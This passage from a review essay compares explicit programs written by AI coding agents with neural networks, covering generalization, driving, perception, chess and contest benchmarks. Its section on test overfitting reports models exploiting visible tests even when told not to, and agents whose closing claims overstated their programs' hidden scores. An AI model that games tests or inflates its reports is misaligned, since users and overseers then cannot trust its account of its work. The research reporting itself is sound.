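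This arithmetic assumes that the builders have listed every condition. If they missed the eleventh, the program has no variable for it and treats situations that differ only in that condition as identical. It applies its rules as usual, so it cannot detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

### Does code generalize better than a neural network?

Researchers have often claimed that policies written as programs handle new situations better than neural networks do. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments behind this claim and found that part of the gap came from differences the original researchers had not controlled for. The programs came from older search methods rather than language models, except in the final test below.

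One experiment used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In the original study, learned policies drove faster than the programs on the tracks they had trained on, then crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly. They trained new neural policies with this reward:

reward = βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the center line. Lowering β from its original value of 1 to 0.5 halves the credit for speed along the track, so the penalties for drifting sideways and leaving the center count for more. The table shows average lap times, with the share of policies that finished each new track in parentheses.

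| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks mostly generalized, but many never learned to drive. Only 13 of 30 completed the easier training track and 4 of 15 the harder one, and the table's percentages exclude the networks that failed. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the programs would have crashed on new tracks if they had been better optimized for speed.

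A second experiment used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The policies trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 squares and then faced grids of 100×100. The programs could sense only the squares around the robot, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow view as the programs, plus a record of its last action. These are the average scores on the large grids, where 1 is the maximum:

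| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Simple network with the narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A policy with a narrow view can learn a strategy that works in a maze of any size, such as following the right-hand wall. The simplicity of the network mattered too, since a more complicated network with the same view and a built-in memory scored between 0.00 and 0.37 on the large grids.

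In the third experiment, getting a car out of a parking space, neither the programs nor the networks clearly did better. The policies trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars and were tested on gaps of 11 to 12. The programs' success rate fell less, from 26% to 16%, but it started much lower than the networks' rate, which fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, which no network did.

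Rajabpour and colleagues also chose a task where code should have an advantage: mazes with wide corridors, where following a wall does not work and a good solution must keep a list of places still to explore. Using an open language model, FunSearch produced a breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start one step at a time until it reaches the goal. The program solved all its test mazes at both the 20×20 training size and 100×100. A network with memory averaged about 0.1 at both sizes.

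This comparison has the same kind of flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues criticize elsewhere, because the printed program reads the position of every wall and of the goal, whereas the network apparently sensed only nearby squares. The FunSearch result also comes from a single run, but it does show how code can generalize very far, since a correct search algorithm works for any size of map. A controller full of tuned numbers has no such guarantee. For example, the cylinder controller from Garnier and colleagues failed in a faster flow.

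The same holds for the robot programs in *SEAR* (2026), which language models wrote and researchers then ran unchanged under simulated faults. Success fell from 67% to 60% to 52% as the faults grew from moderate to most severe, and from 73% to 37% to 4% when the fault was noise in the robot's readings of its own position. An agent that had never practiced with noisy readings might have written code that averaged them, but with enough noise, no rule can recover the missing information.

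### Programs that fit the tests too closely

A coding agent can also narrow the range of situations a program handles by tuning it to the cases it happens to test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found this to be a clear problem when language models fix bugs in real software. The new code passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones. Telling a model not to use the tests does not reliably prevent this. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that, of 854 individual tests, models that could see the tests solved 213 to 230 more than models that could not. Models that were told not to use the tests they saw still solved 211 to 227 more.

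*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studied how carefully coding agents check the controllers they write. The researchers gave agents a game's description, an interface and an empty file, and let them work until they chose to stop. One game was an unpublished dungeon game, so the agents could not have seen it before. Huang and Xiao saved every version of each controller and later scored it on starting conditions, or seeds, that the agent had never seen.

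Agents ended 91 dungeon-game sessions themselves, and in 65 of these they did not test the final program on any new seed. The scores they measured along the way showed no consistent bias, but their closing claims were too optimistic, with 18 of 21 higher than the program's hidden score.

Skill at fixing individual bugs did not prevent such failures. In one session of the strategy game *Civilization*, five newly built settlers died. The agent blamed enemy attacks, and its first two fixes failed. It then found a log line showing that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food, changed the rule for building them, and confirmed the fix by replaying the same game. The finished program still won 2 of its 16 hidden games.

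The best agents still produced programs that worked well on new seeds. GPT-6 Astra's dungeon programs, for example, cleared 97.9% of the hidden seeds. New conditions were harder. Astra's *Civilization* programs won every hidden game against a single opponent, the setting they were written for, but only 74% of the decided games in seven other settings. Most of the losses came in games with a second opponent.

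Huang and Xiao found that replacing an agent's test cases with fresh ones partway through a session raised the finished program's success rate by 12.4 percentage points. All nine completed comparisons showed a gain, though three others never finished. The extra testing takes little effort in a game, but fresh cases with known right answers are much harder to get in a hospital or on a road.

### Automated driving

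Road traffic produces more unforeseen situations than any game, and for years engineers wrote much of the planning code for automated cars by hand. Tesla abandoned that approach for city streets in early 2024. The company announced in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. Tesla had an unusual advantage because its customers' cars could supply the training clips.

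An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a programmed response can fail. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the response did not allow for a person under the car. Cruise also used learned components, so the accident is not clear evidence against hand-written code.

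The evidence for learned planners is mixed as well. Tesla's system requires a driver to supervise it, so its crash figures measure the car and the driver together. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. A neural network can also fail in unforeseen situations, and engineers can't fix it by changing a faulty line of code.

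Waymo's driverless taxis have much stronger safety figures. A 2025 study by the company's own researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have on comparable roads. Waymo combines learned models with separate checks on the car's planned path, so its record does not show that either approach is safer alone. Hand-written planning remains competitive in ordinary traffic. In 2023, a planner built largely on simple rules won a competition that used recorded city driving, though such recordings contain few of the rare situations that cause failures.

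### Writing rules for imagined cases

If labor is cheap, an agent can try to prepare a system for more situations before it fails. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to carry out tasks on a computer. The system generates variants of each task with different details and starting states, and the program must handle all of them before it is used.

An agent can also search for the worst cases. Microsoft routes some of its network traffic with a rule that sends small flows along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. The rule does badly when a few large flows share a bottleneck with many small ones, because the small flows have already taken the capacity. Microsoft used the rule because such traffic is uncommon, but performance can drop by 30% when it occurs.

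In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) used an analysis tool to find the inputs where this rule did worst. They then gave a language model those inputs and an explanation of what went wrong. In one region of difficult traffic, the new rule handled large flows first. In the worst case, the resulting programs did about 28 times better than programs from FunSearch, which scores candidates on random samples. On a much larger network, the worst gap from the best possible routing fell from 46% to 27%, so serious failures remained.

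This remedy works well when somebody can describe the possible inputs mathematically, as with network traffic. Karimi and colleagues searched for bad inputs only once, against the original rule, because their tool needed a mathematical model of the rule and language models could not reliably write one. *RAISE* (2026) makes the wider point that rules tuned on a fixed set of cases are not guaranteed to work when the cases change.

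Practice with one fault may not help an AI agent write programs that handle others. *SEAR* had agents practice with one fault, then tested their programs under different ones. On those tests, the programs scored between 10 points worse and 10 points better than programs the same models had written before encountering any fault.

### Calling a language model for unfamiliar inputs

Another design handles ordinary cases with code that costs little to run and passes unusual ones to a language model, which has the broad knowledge that Lenat wanted. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* describes a system with a check before each action that can hand the task to a general agent or, in sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance, to a person.

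It is hard to tell which cases the builders did not foresee. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 cases are unforeseen, and a detector catches 80% of them while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The model then receives about 1,080 cases, which is affordable, but the other 20 unforeseen cases still go through the ordinary code with no warning.

A detector that flags only unfamiliar inputs would also have missed McCarthy's cholera patient, since cholera was in MYCIN's vocabulary. A language model that reviewed the recommendation would probably have brought up fluids. Reviewing every recommendation costs more than reviewing only those based on unfamiliar inputs, but it might well be worth it for prescriptions.

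Falling back on a model also takes time. A program for prescribing drugs can wait a minute for the model's answer, but a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels 14 meters every second, so its code needs a safe default action until the model responds. That default is often to stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

### Repairing the code after a failure

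Weng's argument relies most on an agent quickly repairing its code after each failure. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* does this with a "healer". When a program fails during practice, a general agent finishes the task, and a coding model rewrites the program using a summary of the steps that worked.

A repair can be wrong even if the failed case now passes. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) reports that most patches from automatic repair tools pass the available tests without being correct, whichever method produced them. Current coding agents may do better than those tools, but when they have only a single recorded failure, they must still work out how widely the new rule should apply.

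Quick repair suits tasks where errors do little harm and are easy to notice. If a cache rule handles a new workload badly, users wait slightly longer until an agent rewrites it. When the first error does serious harm, repair comes too late. It would protect the next cholera patient but not the one who had already died, and if the same program runs in a thousand hospitals, several patients may be harmed before anybody connects the cases. Calling a model for unfamiliar inputs could prevent the first error, but only if something flags the case and the system can safely wait. Of the three remedies, only searching for bad cases in advance works without a warning at the moment of danger, but it covers only the conditions that a person or agent thought to vary.

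## What explicit code cannot yet do, and systems that mix code with neural networks

A rule for an automated car can start with "if a pedestrian is near the road", but the car's cameras supply only numbers for the color of each pixel, so the car also needs a way to detect pedestrians from those numbers. Neural networks do this far better than any handwritten code, so perception is probably the most serious limit on what a coding agent can build without neural networks.

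### Why images, speech and language resist rules

A color photo of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and no single number shows whether the photo contains a frog. If the frog moves a few pixels or the light changes, most of the numbers change. Speech has the same problem, because recordings of the same word differ with the speaker, the room and the surrounding words.

The numbers contain many weak clues, but someone looking for one decisive clue would find nothing useful. Suppose each clue independently points to the right one of two answers 52% of the time. A majority vote of ten clues is right about 55% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 is right about 90% of the time.

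Real clues are not equally reliable, so the vote should give them different weights. For independent clues, the best weight is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is how often the clue is right. A clue that is right 52% of the time gets a weight of 0.08, and one that is right 48% of the time gets −0.08. An expert could name a clue such as "slightly darker toward the lower left" but couldn't tell which of these two weights to give it, and so whether it counts for or against a frog. An agent could measure the weights on labeled photos, but that would be training a model.

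In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose all the weights of small neural networks itself, without training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photos in ten categories, the networks classified 21% to 28% of photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same designs reached 49% to 71% when trained on 45,000 labeled photos. Ok and Lee attribute the low accuracy to the fact that a weight on a pixel has no meaning that the model can state. Their rules kept Claude from running code on the training photos, so an agent with its usual tools might do better.

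Claude did much better with text. Given only the names of four topics and a list of 2,000 common words, it wrote networks that sorted news articles into those topics with about 84% accuracy. Networks trained from scratch needed between about 2,500 and 9,200 labeled articles to match that. A word like "coach" has a meaning that Claude can state, and it is by itself decent evidence of a sports article.

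Language tasks are harder for explicit code when the answer depends on how words combine. For multiple-choice science questions, Claude designed a table of written facts and a fixed procedure for looking them up. The fifth version answered 54% correctly, against 82% for a small pretrained language model that Ok and Lee tuned on such questions. On the harder questions it scored 38%, where guessing gives 25%. No version could chain several facts together.

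### Programs that see without a neural network

Explicit code can process simple images well. Weng's Breakout program finds the ball by its color. He also tested an easier VizDoom task, in which the player must pick up a medical kit. *Learning Beyond Gradients* reports that a program given information about the objects scored about 1.01, while one that found the kit by its brightness on the screen averaged 0.94 and scored 0.29 in its worst game.

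In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 computer-generated visual puzzles. Each agent saw a starting picture and an instruction, then wrote a program that drew a video of the solution. The best agent scored 0.92 out of 1, against 0.67 for the best model that generates video directly. Luo and colleagues caution that the gap is inflated on the perception puzzles, because code can locate and measure objects exactly in computer-generated pictures. For some puzzles, the agent's neural network had already worked out the answer from the picture, and the program only drew it.

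Real images are harder for explicit code. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses a language model to write up to 1,000 short functions, each measuring one property of the input. One function counts the loose ends in a handwritten digit, because a 5 has more than an 8. A random forest, a large set of decision trees fitted to examples, then combines the measurements.

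| Task | Written functions and forest | Forest on raw pixels | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Small pictures of clothing | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% |

The written functions came close to the neural networks, but so did a forest with no written functions, which means these tests are too easy to show much. Poesia and Sampaio also point out that their method is limited because its functions work directly from the input and don't build on each other, while a deep network builds complicated features out of simpler ones, layer by layer.

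Medical scans are a more demanding test. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents wrote programs that outline structures such as heart chambers and tumors. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well a program's outline overlaps the reference outline. When the researchers banned neural networks in one part of the study, the best programs averaged 0.49 across nine sets of two-dimensional images, against 0.61 for nnU-Net, a specialist neural network. Results varied a lot. The written program beat nnU-Net on one set of heart ultrasounds, 0.75 to 0.72, and lost on another, 0.48 to 0.80.

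When the researchers allowed neural networks, the agents' scores on these images rose in all 22 matched comparisons, by 0.11 on average, and their best programs nearly matched nnU-Net. The agents also had eight hours instead of four, which may explain a little of the gain. On three-dimensional scans, the best programs without networks beat the agents' own networks, 0.69 to 0.66. The agents had no GPU, and training on three-dimensional scans takes a lot of computation. Where training was feasible, the cheap labor was more useful for writing training code than for writing rules.

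### A flower recognizer built from named parts

Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python. In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, attempted a small piece of it as part of a plan for AI systems that people can audit. They did not ban neural networks. They used several tiny ones, each with a job that a person can name, and joined them through an ontology of one ImageNet category, which consists mostly of daisies:

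```
flower
    flower head
        petal
        disk
    leaf
    stem
```

They built the recognizer in four steps:

1. Segment Anything, a large neural network that divides pictures into regions, cut each photo into pieces.
2. Segerie and Gédéon sorted the pieces into petals, disks, leaves and stems by hand, because the language models they tried were too unreliable.
3. They trained one network of 960 weights to recognize each kind of piece. Each was right about 90% of the time.
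4. They trained a network of 25 weights to recognize flower heads from the petal and disk results, and another to recognize the whole flower.

The finished recognizer was right 76% of the time on a set in which half the photos showed the flower, so guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network with fewer than 1,000 weights was right 92% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the recognizer, because its six networks have about 3,900 weights in total and it also used Segment Anything and the hand sorting.

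One advantage of the recognizer was that an engineer could inspect or repair one part without retraining the rest. When Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal network with another they had trained separately, accuracy did not noticeably fall. The same design probably also made the recognizer less accurate. Its last network receives only the results for the flower head, leaf and stem, while an ordinary network can use any helpful clue in the photo, including ones nobody has a name for.

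### Montezuma's Revenge

Weng sees a second limit in tasks that need long plans. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid, avoiding traps and collecting keys, and can play for a long time before scoring. One early program got much closer to the first key but still scored zero.

The best of Codex's unattended runs scored 400 points. Its program plays 86 macro-actions, each a short series of moves, in a fixed order over 1,769 steps. It hardly reacts to the screen, so if an enemy were in a different place, the program would carry on with moves that no longer fit. Weng reports the score for a single starting condition.

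Weng concludes that this kind of game needs programs with reusable sequences of moves, long-term memory and a way to return to the plan after something goes wrong. Code can express all of these, so the failure is weaker evidence of a permanent limit than the image results. The game has also long been one of the hardest in the Atari set for reinforcement learning.

### Whether strong performance needs one large network

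Segerie and Gédéon think their proposal depends on whether a system made of separate, explainable parts can become as capable as one large network in which everything connects to everything else. They call this question "non-connectionism scalability".

Segerie and Gédéon's main argument that explicit code can match deep learning is that AI could supply far more programming labor than humans have. Human programmers never solved Go or ImageNet without deep learning, but they are slow. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that Watson took about 100 person-years and Google's whole codebase about 600,000, and they cite a forecast that copies of a single model could do 1.8 million years of work in 2030. They also note that researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a neural network that taught itself the game, and taught them to grandmasters. So at least some of what a network learns comes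 in pieces that people can understand.

Their last argument is a calculation. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that is 100 million lines, about the size of macOS. This assumes that a concept fits into ten lines, but Segerie and Gédéon themselves used a trained network of 960 weights for the single concept "petal". The AlphaZero result has a similar gap, since a grandmaster can learn a concept from example positions without anyone writing it as code.

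Segerie and Gédéon accept that writing a better Go player than AlphaZero from scratch might be much harder than writing all of Google's software. For perception, the evidence so far is mostly against their position, because explicit code lacks a large set of weights learned from data, and more programmers don't supply those. The question is more open for Go and chess, where the program has the exact position and can play as many practice games as needed.

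### Chess and Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program that plays far better than any human, shows how far hand-written code can go and where a neural network took over. Its two main parts are a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation, which scores each position where the search stops. Stockfish plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

A very simple evaluation just counts material:

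score = (P − p) + 3(N − n) + 3(B − b) + 5(R − r) + 9(Q − q)

The capital letters stand for the numbers of White's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the small letters for Black's. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation added many more terms, for things like king safety.

By Segerie and Gédéon's count, Stockfish stayed at about 14,000 lines of code between version 1.0 and version 10, while its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528. With that 780-point lead, version 10 should score about 99% against version 1.0. An automatic system tested each proposed change, so the developers could keep only those that helped. XCON kept growing, but it had to keep up with Digital's changing products, while the rules of chess stay the same.

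In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network to evaluate positions. This made the program stronger, and in 2024 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation. The network's input is which pieces stand on which squares. Most of that stays the same after a move, so an ordinary processor can update the score quickly, which matters for a program that checks millions of positions per second. The search, the rules of the game and the rules for which moves to skip are still code.

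Chess positions are like photos in this respect. Besides material, their evaluation depends on many small features whose value varies with the rest of the board, and training sets those values better than people do. Poesia and Sampaio's method gives a rough idea of how the amount of data affects this. Their written functions and forest of decision trees, with no search beyond one move, picked Stockfish's top move 33.5% of the time after training on 200,000 positions, and more data barely helped. A neural network picked it 30.3% of the time after training on 50 million positions and 58.5% after 500 million.

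### Where to put the learned part

A designer who is willing to use a neural network still has to decide which part of the system should be neural. The table gives four options. The performance figures come from different tasks, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Learned part | Explicit part | Performance | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Decision | 96.1% on CIFAR-10, against 98.0% with a trained decision step | How the system used what it recognized |
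| Each named component | The plan that joins them | 76% on flowers, against 92% for an ordinary network | Which components it found |
| How to combine measurements | The measurements | 88.5% on clothing, against 90.9% for a neural network | What it measured |
| Evaluation of positions | Search | Stronger than Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation | Which moves it considered, but not why it liked a position |

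The first row, from another of Ok and Lee's experiments, shows how much good recognition helps. They used DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on unlabeled images, to sort small patches of each photo into 256 visual types. Claude looked at five photos for each type, named what it saw, and wrote a table of how strongly each type suggests each category. Claude reached 96.1% this way, compared with at most 28% from raw pixels. Most of the improvement comes from DINOv2, because training on the same types with only 100 labeled photos gave 95.8%.

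Putting code after recognition therefore loses little accuracy, but it may not add any. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), a coding agent wrote the last step of an image classifier that had to learn new categories from a few photos each. The agent mostly rediscovered a standard method, which averages the network's output for each category and assigns a new photo to the nearest average, and its programs did not beat that method.

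Code helps more when the decision is logical. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026) gives the example of finding the rule that separates two sets of pictures. A model that handles images and text proposed "contains candles", which was also true of a picture in the wrong set. When the model named the objects and a program tested combinations of them, the system found the correct rule, "candles and a birthday cake". A reader can easily check this rule. But if the model misses a candle, the program will apply the correct rule to the wrong facts, and nothing in the code will show the error.

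The third option makes some mistakes easy to diagnose. Poesia and Sampaio trained a forest to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird that appeared on land, but only 84% of those that appeared on water. For one of the errors, two of the three most influential functions measured vegetation, so the forest was relying on the background instead of the bird. A researcher could find the same problem in a neural network, but would have to design a test for it. However, the forests can get very large, and one chess model used up to 50,000 lines of written functions.

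A designer can also write the weights and train them afterward. Ok and Lee trained Claude's topic classifiers on 100 labeled articles and reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 45% to 64% for the same networks starting from random weights. With 10,000 articles, the advantage shrank to between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points. Cheap labor can replace scarce data this way, but training can change any of the weights, so Claude's reasons for choosing them may no longer apply.

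For robots, Weng suggests using small networks for recognizing objects and code for the rules, safety limits and recovery from failures, with a language model revising the code between runs. In HuGo, the robot-programming system, the learned part also controls balance and grip. As designers give more of the work to the network, it becomes harder to explain an accident by reading the code. For example, a robot may have a clear rule to stop for people and still hit someone its network did not recognize as a person.

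## Whether AI-built specialist systems reverse the bitter lesson

The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers is explicit knowledge about one domain, but a general language model and a large search produced it. The result could therefore count against the bitter lesson if one looks at the formula, or for it if one looks at how the formula was found.

### Three readings of Sutton's essay

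On one reading, AI-built specialists vindicate the lesson. Sutton wanted agents to find good approximations of a complicated world, and added that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". AlphaEvolve fits this well, since no engineer wrote the formula. A system fits less well when its language model takes ideas from textbooks. PromptPO solved its grid worlds with value iteration, a method the model learned from data, as Sutton recommends, but that people invented.

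On another reading, the specialists reverse the lesson, because the system that does the work contains domain knowledge. Sutton wanted agents that discover, "not which contain what we have discovered". Taken literally, this rules out only human discoveries and would allow a formula found by a machine. But his reason was that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and makes a method worse at using more computation, which could also be true of rules written by an agent. Specialists would reverse the lesson only if they kept their lead over general methods as computation grew.

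On the remaining reading, the lesson depends on human labor being scarce and no longer applies when labor is cheap. Sutton supports this when he writes that "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other." But he also calls the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for the lesson. AI labor is itself computation, so a company that buys ten times as much of it uses ten times as much computation, which is close to what Sutton recommends. This makes the labor reading hard to separate from the vindication reading.

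### An observation that would separate them

Suppose a coding agent writes a specialist system today, and a stronger general model comes out next year. Researchers could then compare the old specialist system, the new model doing the task directly, and a new specialist system written by the new model, giving each the same total computation.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The old specialist still wins | The lesson is reversed for this task |
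| The new specialist wins, and the old one loses to the new model | The lesson is vindicated, or it was about labor |
| The new model wins working directly | The lesson holds, and the task doesn't need a specialist |

The researchers could interpret the middle result by building the new specialist twice, once with rules and procedures from human experts and once without. If the rules and procedures stop helping as models improve, the vindication reading is right. If they keep helping and the only obstacle was the work of updating them, the labor reading is right.

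The contests so far cover only parts of this test. Most involve scaffolding, the code and instructions that people put around a language model to manage its memory and control how it samples and checks answers. The language model still performs most of the task, so these contests are weaker evidence about stand-alone programs like Weng's Breakout player.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist with the general model that followed it. The specialist, o1-ioi, was the general model o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-made strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. The strategy worked like this:

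1. Split each problem into the parts that earn points separately.
2. Sample 10,000 programs for each part.
3. Run them on test inputs written by the model, and group the programs that give the same outputs.
4. Rank the groups, using a learned score and the number of failed tests.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI's next general model, o3, did not use this strategy. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 answers from o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

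| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi with the hand-made strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 without it | 2724 | 396 |

With the hand-made strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156. But o3 passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 without that strategy, and had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two outputs.

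This fits Sutton's account closely, with some reservations. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation and tested it after the contest. It also did not report how o3 would score with the old strategy added, so the strategy might still be worth some points even though o3 did not need it for a gold medal.

People have since built new specialists on newer models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used sampling, grouping and ranking to take the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score at IOI 2025. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained two models on past contest problems and added a procedure called GenCorrect. It submits ten programs, gives the model their scores, and repeats this for five rounds. These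 are the IOI 2025 scores out of 600:

| Model | One attempt, before contest training | One attempt, after contest training | 50 submissions with GenCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 30 billion weights | 130 | 291 | 468 |
| Nemotron, 550 billion weights | 273 | 304 | 502 |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 396 | none | not reported |

Contest training more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the large one's. In a single attempt, GLM-5.2 beat both contest-trained models. Submitting 50 programs with feedback added 177 points for the small model and 198 for the large one, but GLM-5.2 could presumably gain from the same procedure.

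GenCorrect also contains less human strategy than o1-ioi did. It gives the model the whole problem, lets it choose which parts to work on, and needs at most 1,000 programs per problem. A version of the large model adapted to the contest then scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems under the contestants' time and submission limits. The best contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but it is still good evidence that after a general model overtakes a specialist, a specialist rebuilt on a newer model can regain the lead.

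### Mathematical olympiads

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, after people had translated the problems into formal language. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems for a reasoning mode of the company's general model.

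The two sets of problems differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the general model clearly caught up. AlphaProof still had the advantage that a computer can check its Lean proofs, while a mathematician has to read a proof written in English.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has two tries at applying the same change to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition on these puzzles scored 24%, while the general model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. Competition entries had to run on limited hardware, so the gap overstates the general model's advantage.

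One independent researcher built the engineered system that led in February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system collected up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from three general models, which worked from text, from pictures and by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and voted on the best answers. This often selected a correct answer that most of the candidates had missed. The system scored 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% at about $16 for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard.

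Land built it over several months with AI help on both the code and the design, so it is a fair example of what one person can build with cheap engineering. Its lead lasted only days before Google announced that Deep Think had scored 84.6%, a result that the ARC Prize Foundation, the benchmark's organizer, had verified.

Land had predicted that the gap between his system and its best single model would probably narrow as models improved. Some of his attempts to build in human ideas about how to think lowered the score. Giving the models a fixed reasoning template, or having them refine their answers repeatedly, made the results worse because it made the candidates more alike.

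### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions and must work out the goal for themselves. Scoring depends on efficiency as well as completion:

level score = (human's actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs 40 actions where a typical person needs 20 gets 25% for that level. The score for one level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more.

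ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on non-public games with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the 37-point difference is evidence that better memory helps, but little evidence about whether specialized knowledge does.

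The fair comparison with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, a very large improvement between general models. Press coverage often compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games show how much the surrounding software can matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and compressing its history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports about 99% for the same model as a coding agent with files, code and a strict checking procedure. The software vendor Strands Agents claims that its harness took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%,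 compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard, but this should carry less weight because it is the company's own unverified figure.

Rodionov tested which human-designed requirements a coding agent still needs. He compared four versions of an agent:

- The first kept a description of the game in words.
- The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
- The third also received regular instructions to simplify that program.
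- The fourth also had to replay its recorded moves in the simulator and match every recorded screen exactly.

All four versions could write and run code at any time. With GPT-5.5, the version that kept only a description scored higher than the one that also had to maintain a simulator. The version with every requirement came first in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, but used much more computation. Using a stronger model or allowing more reasoning time often made more difference than the choice of version.

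With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, the version with only a description completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The requirements were no longer needed to finish the games efficiently, though the full version still scored higher and succeeded with less reasoning effort. The games were public before Sol was released, so the model may have seen material about them in training.

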